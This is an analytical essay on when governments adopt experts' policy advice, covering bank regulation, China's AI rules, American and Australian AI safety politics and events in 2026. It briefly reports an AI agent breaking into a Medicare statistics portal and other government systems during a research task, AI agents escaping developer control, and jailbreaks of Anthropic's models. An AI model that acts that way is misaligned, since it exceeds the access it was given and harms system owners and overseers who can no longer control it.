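In *Agents or actors?*, Dargent (2011) argues that each interest would rather leave policy to independent experts than see a rival control it. Hershberg (2015), reviewing Dargent's book *Technocracy and Democracy in Latin America* (2014), finds the argument mostly persuasive. But he objects that it ignores whether a country is a democracy, although Peru was under Alberto Fujimori's authoritarian rule for part of the period the book covers.

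The three accounts differ on when experts lose their influence. If it depends on a leader's backing, they lose it when the leader goes, and if it depends on uncertainty, they lose it once politicians think they understand the problem. In Dargent's account, experts can keep their influence through both changes, provided that rival interests stay balanced and removing the experts remains risky.

### Britain's banking commission

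In 2010 Britain's new government asked the Independent Commission on Banking, five experts led by the economist John Vickers, how to make banks safer after the 2008 crisis. The commission also helped the two governing parties postpone an argument over breaking up the big banks, which Vince Cable, the Liberal Democrat business secretary, wanted and many Conservatives did not.

The commission's final report of September 2011 proposed a "ring-fence", which would require large banks to put ordinary deposits in a separate subsidiary to protect it from trading losses. The commission estimated that its proposals would cost banks between £4 billion and £7 billion a year. George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, accepted the ring-fence anyway. Cable, the Bank of England and the Labour opposition all supported it, and Parliament passed the law in 2013.

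Osborne resisted the commission on the leverage ratio, which sets how much capital a bank needs for every £100 of assets, however safe those assets look. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. The planned international minimum was 3%, and the commission wanted up to 4.06% for the largest ring-fenced banks. That increase would cut the assets a bank could hold from 33 times its capital to about 25 times. In 2012 the government kept to 3%, partly because a higher ratio would hit lenders with many low-risk mortgages hardest.

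A parliamentary commission led by Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative MP, then pressed for a higher ratio, and Osborne passed the question to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In 2014 the committee announced a minimum of 3% plus extra capital for the most important banks, which could bring the total to 4.05%. Martin Taylor, one of Vickers's four colleagues on the original commission, by then sat on the committee. The committee's decision revived most of the advice that the government had apparently refused two years earlier.

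The Vickers commission got most of what it recommended on bank capital. However, the 4.05% leverage requirement applied only to a bank with the largest possible buffer, and in 2016 the Bank of England chose a sliding scale that gave most ring-fenced banks a much smaller one. Vickers complained publicly that this was weaker than his commission had intended.

| Proposal in 2011 | The government's first response | What happened later |
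|---|---|---|
| Ring-fence for ordinary banking | Accepted | Took effect in 2019; ministers loosened it in 2025 |
| Leverage ratio of up to 4.06% | Refused; kept 3% | The Bank of England allowed for up to 4.05%, but most banks faced less |
| More loss-absorbing capacity across whole banking groups | Exempted overseas business that posed no risk to British taxpayers | Newer international rules replaced much of it |
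| Tight limits on derivatives inside the ring-fence | Allowed simple ones for customers | Ministers permitted more kinds of business in 2025 |
| Switching bank accounts within seven days | Accepted | Started in 2013 |

In February 2025, UK ministers raised the deposit threshold above which banks must set up a ring-fence from £25 billion to £35 billion. Two months later, the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK wrote to the government asking it to abolish the ring-fence. Barclays didn't sign the letter. In July, the Treasury announced a review of the rules. The four banks had already paid to comply, so past spending doesn't reliably make firms defend a rule.

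Each account explains part of this history. Osborne's backing mattered in the first round, as Williamson and Haggard would expect. The crisis had made politicians willing to listen, and the loosening came after memories of it had faded, which fits Haas's account. Dargent's account best explains the return of the leverage ratio, because the Bank of England had expertise and standing of its own and ministers could not easily ignore it, though Osborne had chosen to refer the question to the Bank.

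An AI adviser would find it harder to repeat Vickers's success. Vickers gave his advice soon after British taxpayers had rescued two of the country's largest banks, so voters already knew what weak rules could cost them. No failure of a frontier model has yet cost them a comparable amount.

### China's rules for generative AI

China is a test case without competitive elections. On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, published draft rules for AI that generates text and images. The final version, published on 13 July, was much easier on developers.

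| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must ensure that it is true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem promptly; no three-month limit |
| Users' real names | Required | Dropped |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China can't use the service |
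| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan in some cases | Dropped; penalties under other laws apply |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Kept |
| Security assessment | Required before public release | Kept for services that could influence public opinion |

That change made the rules workable as well as cheaper to follow, because no developer could have guaranteed that billions of pages of training data were true. The government kept the controls that mattered most to the Communist Party and removed several that would have slowed the country's companies down.

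Chinese legal scholars and policy researchers had criticised the draft in articles and at seminars. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes their criticism as one influence on the final text. The Cyberspace Administration had published the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final rules. They included the economic planning commission and the science and industry ministries, which want AI companies to grow. On 28 April, the Party's Politburo had called for attention to the development of general AI as well as its risks.

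The scholars may have persuaded officials, or the economic ministries may have wanted a lighter text anyway and found the scholars useful. Officials do not publish their internal arguments, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. These experts also had an easier task than a safety adviser would, because their advice saved firms money.

The case partly answers Hershberg's objection. Rival ministries can give experts some room to influence policy even where voters have no say, since each ministry wants arguments against the others. The case also suggests that governments can worry about costs to firms even without elections or campaign donors. California and China have very different political systems, yet both adopted rules that developers could meet without delaying their products much.

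### Who belongs to the AI safety coalition

The American coalition for AI safety in 2025 and 2026 is a loose set of groups with different goals. Its oldest part consists of officials who came from research centres and fellowships. Several came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), including its founding director, Jason Matheny, who worked in the Biden White House and now runs RAND, a large research organisation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies.

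This group won the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which RAND had helped to shape, according to Politico, and lost it when Trump revoked the order. None of Dargent's protections was strong. Experts disagreed about how dangerous AI was, so a new president could easily find some who opposed the rule, and nobody expected dropping it to hurt him politically. *Populists and Technocrats in Latin America* (Barrenechea and Dargent, 2020) argues that populist leaders get on better with economic experts than people assume, depending on what the leader promised voters and the state of the economy when he rose to power. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, the experts' main achievement, so he was unlikely to cooperate with them.

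National-security and finance officials joined later and for other reasons. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the White House's hands-off approach began to break down in the spring, as more powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos arrived. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles listened to him. According to Axios, Amazon also took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed the letter that put export controls on the company.

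Bessent's involvement could help safety advisers in the long run. Banks would lose a great deal if an AI system broke into their computers, and they are as well organised as any developer, so they could become the rival interest that Dargent thinks experts need. So far, officials have taken up the experts' worry but given them little say. CAISI played only a marginal part in the decision on Anthropic. Haas would expect uncertain leaders to turn to specialists, but in June 2026 they were listening to a large technology company, while Thomas Lind, head of policy at the National Cyber Director's office, was preparing to leave.

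Child-safety groups and trade unions can bring large numbers of voters, which the specialists have never had. They helped to defeat the proposed ban on state AI rules in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a shorter, five-year version with exceptions for child safety, but she abandoned it after advocates argued that the exceptions were too weak. The Teamsters union, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to a ban.

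Safety advisers' allies have their own priorities. Parents' groups mostly want limits on chatbots that talk to children, and unions want a say over software that manages or replaces workers. A legislator can satisfy either group without requiring any tests of frontier models. The coalition is therefore much better at blocking a law that all its members dislike than at passing the one that safety advisers want most.

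### The charge that the network serves its donors

Critics say that officials from research centres serve the centres' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes this argument using records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the records, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy while Matheny was at the White House. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and research institutes. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

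CSET's funding is the main reason for suspicion. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had written to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside". Cruz had his own stake in the argument, since he later led the push for the ban on state AI rules.

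Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same act to hire AI experts.

The records show the connections, but they contain no instruction from a donor or a company. The government reimbursed Buchanan's salary, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time there. The chip controls would also have been a poor way to favour Anthropic, because it was a small start-up when the government introduced them in 2022 and they helped its larger American rivals just as much. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

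Even if that defence holds, donors still have a good deal of influence. If one foundation pays for most of the country's specialists in a new subject, it affects which experts a president can find, even if it never tells them what to think. An equally qualified researcher who worried more about surveillance or jobs might never have had a centre to run. This is agenda-setting, in the terms of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and freedom-of-information requests are unlikely to uncover it.

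In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits from it personally. But if the charity keeps the shares, the money available for AI policy research will rise and fall with the value of a company that the research may affect. Selling the shares would address this conflict better.

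The same test should apply to advisers who favour lighter rules. David Sacks was a technology investor when he advised the White House on AI, and that doesn't prove his advice was wrong either. In both cases it is reasonable to ask who gains from the advice, and then whether people with nothing to gain reach the same conclusion.

### What firms' support costs the adviser

Developers have publicly asked for regulation since at least May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He may have changed his mind as Chinese competitors caught up, but he had proposed the licence when no such law was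 close to passing.

| Duty | Did leading developers already do it? | What they said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and test results | Mostly | Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law, SB 53 |
| Have an outside audit every year | In part; they used some outside testers | OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law |
| Obey different rules in each state | Increasingly | OpenAI wants a federal law to override them |
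| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Only under their own policies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's vetoed bill; Anthropic cautiously favoured a softened version |
| Get the government's approval before release | No | Altman proposed it in 2023 and rejected it in 2025 |

Firms mostly support duties they already meet. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. Such a law can still be useful, because it stops a firm from abandoning those practices when competition gets tougher, and it binds rivals that never adopted them. But an adviser can learn little from this support about how the firm would react to a duty that changed its plans. Audits are a partial exception, since the Illinois law requires more than developers were doing. In September 2026 six technology companies also accepted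 outside auditors in a White House accord, though it is voluntary.

An adviser may still do better by accepting a firm's terms. Suppose her full proposal, which includes a 30-day wait before release, would avoid £500 million of harm but has only a 20% chance of passing. Its expected value is £100 million. A developer offers its support if she drops the wait. The proposal without the wait would avoid £200 million of harm and has a 70% chance of passing, so its expected value is £140 million and she should accept. If the full proposal had more than a 28% chance, she should refuse. But the developer knows better than she does how hard it would fight the full proposal, and it has a strong incentive to make her think the chance is below 28%.

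A developer's backing can also hurt the adviser's reputation, which the sum leaves out. The developer's competitors and their political friends can describe her as its lobbyist, as Cruz did with Biden's advisers. She also risks being caught up in the firm's quarrels. Collin Burns reportedly lost his job at CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic, and an adviser whom Anthropic had merely praised might also have had trouble that spring.

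Peiffer's review suggests that these problems are worse when the government is the weaker partner. She found that business can capture a coalition more easily if the state lacks basic capacity, and that reforms need to benefit the firms in the coalition as well as protect them. The American testing centre's usual annual budget is less than Anthropic earns in three hours. An adviser in that position can't easily check whether a concession is necessary, and has few other allies if she refuses it.

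Firms might support an expensive slowdown if the law bound them all. Anthropic has indicated that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A developer can't arrange that by itself, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break competition law. A government could require every firm to delay. If an adviser proposed this and Anthropic opposed it, she would learn that the company had supported a slowdown only while it didn't have to act on it.

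## Whether public alarm revives rejected advice

Advisers who lack allies among firms may gain support from voters if something frightens voters enough. Few people think about AI rules in an ordinary year, but after a serious accident, politicians may suddenly want a proposal they had previously rejected.

### How public attention changes what business can get

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper tried to explain why business wins some fights with governments and loses others. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Most voters ignore these rules, but managers care intensely about them because they often lose their jobs when another company buys theirs. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in government. They had more trouble getting their way on executive pay,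 which makes headlines and angers people.

Culpepper concluded that business does best when the public pays little attention to an issue. Firms then benefit from skilled lobbying and from politicians' belief that managers understand the subject better than they do. When the public pays close attention, a politician who defers to managers may lose votes, so business loses much of its advantage.

This predicts that advice that is expensive for firms will usually fail when the public is calm and have a much better chance when it is alarmed, even if the evidence hasn't changed. The earlier formula, which compares a government's political credit with firms' costs, gives the same result. The rule that avoided £500 million of harm failed because the government got credit for only a tenth of the benefit, which made its credit 50 against firms' costs of 60. If an accident raises that share to three-tenths,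 the credit rises to 150 and the rule passes at full strength.

But an accident also gives politicians new evidence that the adviser was right, so a government may revive her advice because of that evidence rather than pressure from voters. The best test of Culpepper's claim is therefore an incident that attracts a lot of attention but does little damage.

### Why alarm may not help the adviser

Public attention may fade before the government has written any rules. The economist Anthony Downs argued in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) that the public discovers a problem with alarm, then realises how much a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. Suppose the credit share in the example falls from 0.3 by 0.02 a month until it returns to 0.1. The full-strength rule passes only if the government decides within nine months, and after that only the weakened version passes. Firms that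 dislike the rule therefore have a good reason to ask for another round of consultation.

Downs added that the agencies and programmes governments create at the height of public alarm usually outlast it. If an adviser gets a law passed before the alarm fades, most of that law may survive.

Alarm can also give power to people other than safety advisers. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that leaders who persuade people that something threatens their survival can take emergency measures outside normal politics. A government that sees AI this way may turn to its intelligence agencies, which already have secret information and strong legal powers. Firms could then pay heavily for measures that no safety adviser had proposed.

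### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

Brooksley Born was a regulator, not an adviser, but her proposals were rejected and later revived. From 1996 she chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American agency that oversees futures markets. By 1998 banks were trading vast amounts of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. The banks traded directly with each other, and regulators could see little of this trading.

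In a paper published on 7 May 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked whether the over-the-counter derivatives market needed rules on matters such as record-keeping, disclosure and capital, but it didn't propose any. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt jointly expressed "grave concerns". The big banks that dealt in derivatives also opposed Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC.

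Her opponents' one serious legal worry was that if the CFTC treated these contracts as futures, courts might declare many existing ones illegal, and a party that was losing money could then refuse to pay. But Congress could have protected existing contracts and still let the CFTC study the market.

Born soon gained evidence for her position when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed in September 1998 and 14 financial firms put in about $3.6 billion to save it. A month later Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on these derivatives for six months. The near-collapse had frightened bankers and officials, but few voters lost anything, so Culpepper would not have expected it to help Born.

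Born left in 1999. That November her successor joined the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission in recommending that Congress exempt most of the market from her old agency's rules. Congress enacted the exemption in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill, settling the question Born had wanted to ask.

The face value of derivatives traded outside exchanges rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value is much larger than the amount anyone can lose. But in September 2008 the insurer AIG, which had used derivatives to sell protection against mortgage losses, couldn't pay what it owed. The Federal Reserve offered it $85 billion, and more public money followed.

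The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required firms to report their derivatives trades and to put many standard contracts through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect deposits from both. The Act revived Born's advice after twelve years, but she did not return to lead the CFTC. Its new chairman, Gary Gensler, had helped to pass the law of 2000 as a Treasury official.

Born spent part of those years on the official commission that investigated the crisis. Six of its ten members, including Born, signed a majority report that called the law of 2000 a key turning point on the way to the crisis. Because she signed it herself and the other four members dissented, the report is limited vindication. Nobody knows what rules her agency would have written in 1998 or whether they would have stopped AIG.

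Once public anger faded, business won back some of what it had lost. In December 2014 Congress again used a spending bill, this time to repeal most of a Dodd-Frank rule that would have pushed some derivatives trading out of insured banks. A court struck down the CFTC's first attempt to limit speculators' positions in 2012, and the agency didn't adopt lasting limits until 2020. The main reporting and clearing duties stayed in place, as Downs would have expected.

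### How Australia dropped its experts' plan

Australia is a test case involving AI and a much smaller accident. In 2024 a temporary group of 12 experts helped the government develop ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI. Ed Husic, the industry minister, published them for consultation on 5 September. According to InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*, the experts had led the work for seven months, and a separate AI Act was one of three legal options. The guardrails would have bound both developers of high-risk AI and businesses that used it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained.

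Industry was divided over the plan. The Australian Information Industry Association, a trade body that had taken part in the expert group, welcomed it and urged the government to adopt the guardrails before the next election (AIIA, 2024).

The government had not adopted the guardrails by the May 2025 election, and Husic lost his post soon afterwards. On 2 December his successor, Tim Ayres, released a National AI Plan that left them out. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in *Keep Australians safe* that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks, and that a new AI Safety Institute would test systems and advise regulators. In his announcement, Ayres stressed private investments that could grow to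 more than $100 billion. Lindblom thought this sort of consideration made politicians careful with business.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor who had sat on the expert group, criticised the plan on the day it came out, calling it a "major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025). Fifteen months earlier, she had been "really pleased" with the proposals.

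The government also abandoned a permanent expert body that it had promised in the 2024 budget. *govt spent 200k on ai group before axing it*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reports that the department chose 12 nominees from 275 applicants, and that Husic had asked them for their documents by February 2025. They then heard nothing for six months. In August an official asked Ayres's office for permission to tell them that the body would not go ahead. The department had spent A$188,337 finding them. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reports that the department publicly confirmed in December that it had dropped the body.

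If the nominees complained, officials were to say that the government had considered the appointments "in light of the rapidly evolving landscape of AI". Rapid change is normally a reason to want expert advice, so this explains little. The government argued more convincingly that an institute with its own staff could test systems and spot gaps in the law, so ministers would not have to rely solely on outsiders. But the institute belongs to the industry department, and its staff may find it harder than a professor would to criticise a minister.

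Ministers had two sets of experts to choose from, and they chose the economists, whose advice cost firms less. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended pausing the guardrails and passing new AI laws only as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years.

### The breach of a health portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the agent had been researching public spending on medicine. The agent also reached three other government systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September through a five-paragraph email to a public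 inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws partly on *The Guardian*'s reporting.

Ministers responded quickly and by 25 September were discussing laws for 2027 that might force AI companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). In October, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and admitted that they could currently choose whether to tell anyone about a breach.

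On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published 18 recommendations from a rapid official review and accepted them all. He also promised an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models.

The new plan revives only part of what the experts proposed in 2024.

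| Subject | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Managing risks | Required | Planned |
| Checking models | Testing and formal assessment | Independent evaluation |
| Human oversight | Required | Not on the published list of duties |
| A way for people to challenge AI decisions | Required | Not on the published list of duties |
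| Telling the government about incidents | Not one of the ten guardrails | Planned, with rapid notice |
| Outside expert advice | Permanent advisory body, promised separately | No plan to revive it |

The case supports Culpepper better than Born's does, because the breach did so little damage. Albanese called its direct effects minor, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records. Yet the government was planning new laws less than a year after saying that existing ones were enough. But ministers had also learned from the incident that a developer could wait weeks before admitting to a break-in, and it was unclear whether this one had violated any Australian law.

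The change of direction was also easier because different firms would pay. The 2024 guardrails would have applied to Australian banks, employers and hospitals that used high-risk AI. The new duties fall on a few developers, most of them American, which employ far fewer Australian voters. The two best-known developers had already publicly accepted the reporting duty. They may resist once ministers set the penalties and decide how independent testing would work.

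As of early December, Australia had no new duty in force and no government bill in Parliament. According to Bot Mutiny, the review told the government only to "consider" compulsory reporting, so Albanese's promises went further than its advice. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, about three to fifteen months after the breach became public. If Australians have lost interest by then, the costlier parts will be the easiest to remove.

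Safety advisers gained influence from the alarm in Australia, at least on paper, because the institute would judge models and a regulator could punish firms that refused to let it. Security agencies gained influence too. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with the AI Safety Institute, the country's electronic intelligence agency and its cyber security coordinator, among others. The government kept the full report secret, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. So even the members of the 2024 expert group can't check whether the review used their work.

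### The United States in 2026

American officials became alarmed earlier than Australian ministers, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Mozilla reported that the model had found 271 security flaws, which the company fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) repeated the figure in a fairly calm assessment, noting that the flaws were of familiar kinds and that the model often got stuck in networks divided into separate zones.

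Washington reacted more strongly. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told *PBS NewsHour* that Mythos "changed all of those conversations" about regulation. The government took a series of steps over the next six months, but its own testing centre, CAISI, played little part in most of them.

| Event in 2026 | Cost the government imposed on firms | Who pressed for it or shaped it | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
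| Concern over Mythos, spring | None | Anthropic's own warnings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Announced testing agreements with three other developers |
| Order on testing models' cyber skills, June | Small; testing was voluntary | Security and finance officials | Reportedly told to stop publishing assessments |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 12 June | Two models offline for about two weeks | Amazon's chief executive, Bessent | Marginal, though it had apparently tested one model |
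| Delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, summer | A later launch | Unclear | Marginal |
| Break-ins by AI agents, summer | No new federal duty | Not applicable | None reported |
| Accord with AI companies, 29 September | None that the firms had not accepted | Trump and company executives | None reported |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | None yet | Intelligence, defence, competition and personnel officials | None of the named leaders works there |

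### The order that took two models offline

The export controls were by far the most expensive step for any firm. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Jassy was worried about "jailbreaks", ways of getting round the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. On Friday night the government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

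The two sides disagreed about nearly everything else. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem and that the government had acted reluctantly. Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new models from reaching customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). The White House also raised a separate concern, saying that Anthropic had earlier given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with links to the Chinese Communist Party. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had already withdrawn that access.

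Anthropic earned about $90 million a day, or $1.26 billion in two weeks. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, the controls cost about $126 million, some 90 times the earlier estimate of the legal bill for New York's RAISE Act. The tenth is a guess, and many customers probably switched to Anthropic's older models, which would reduce the loss. Even so, no American safety law has yet cost a developer anything close to this amount.

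CAISI gained no authority from the episode. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers had judged the company's safeguards to be very strong, yet a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had more effect. Amazon had conflicting interests, because it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sold competing models. Jassy may have been right to worry, but the government published no evidence that would let other experts check whether the facts supported its decision. Ramkumar said that many security specialists who had seen Amazon's report thought officials had overreacted.

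Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. If so, one group of officials cleared the model and another forced it offline within days. An adviser with a recognised role in the process might have prevented this, or at least made the second group explain why it disagreed with the first.

The episode is weaker evidence about Culpepper's claim than it seems, because the alarm was inside the government, much like the fright over Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. It took about a day and involved a few officials and executives, before most people had heard of the problem.

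### An accord and a task force

Several AI agents escaped their developers' control that summer, including the one that reached the Australian portal. Executives warned publicly that AI could go rogue, but Trump largely dismissed their warnings. On 29 September he announced that leading companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal and outside reviews of their work. Companies that break it face no legal penalty. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that Sacks had recently told executives who wanted to slow down to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV.

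On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by his intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among its other leaders. CAISI, which had lost two directors since April, had no representative among them. Clayton has called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development.

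The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027 if the period is counted from the announcement. No report had appeared by early December. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the plan had no lasting basis because Congress had not authorised it.

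The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate AI-related prosecutions and give legal advice on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors can punish people who misuse a model, but they are not well placed to assess its safety before release.

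These bodies are better evidence for the objection that alarm empowers security officials than for a revival of expert advice. But the Force could still revive some of that advice. Its charter reportedly asks whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. In 2025, California's experts recommended a system for reporting AI incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's Parliament that they would welcome one. If the Force proposes such a system, Congress will be considering a measure that leading firms have already said they would accept.
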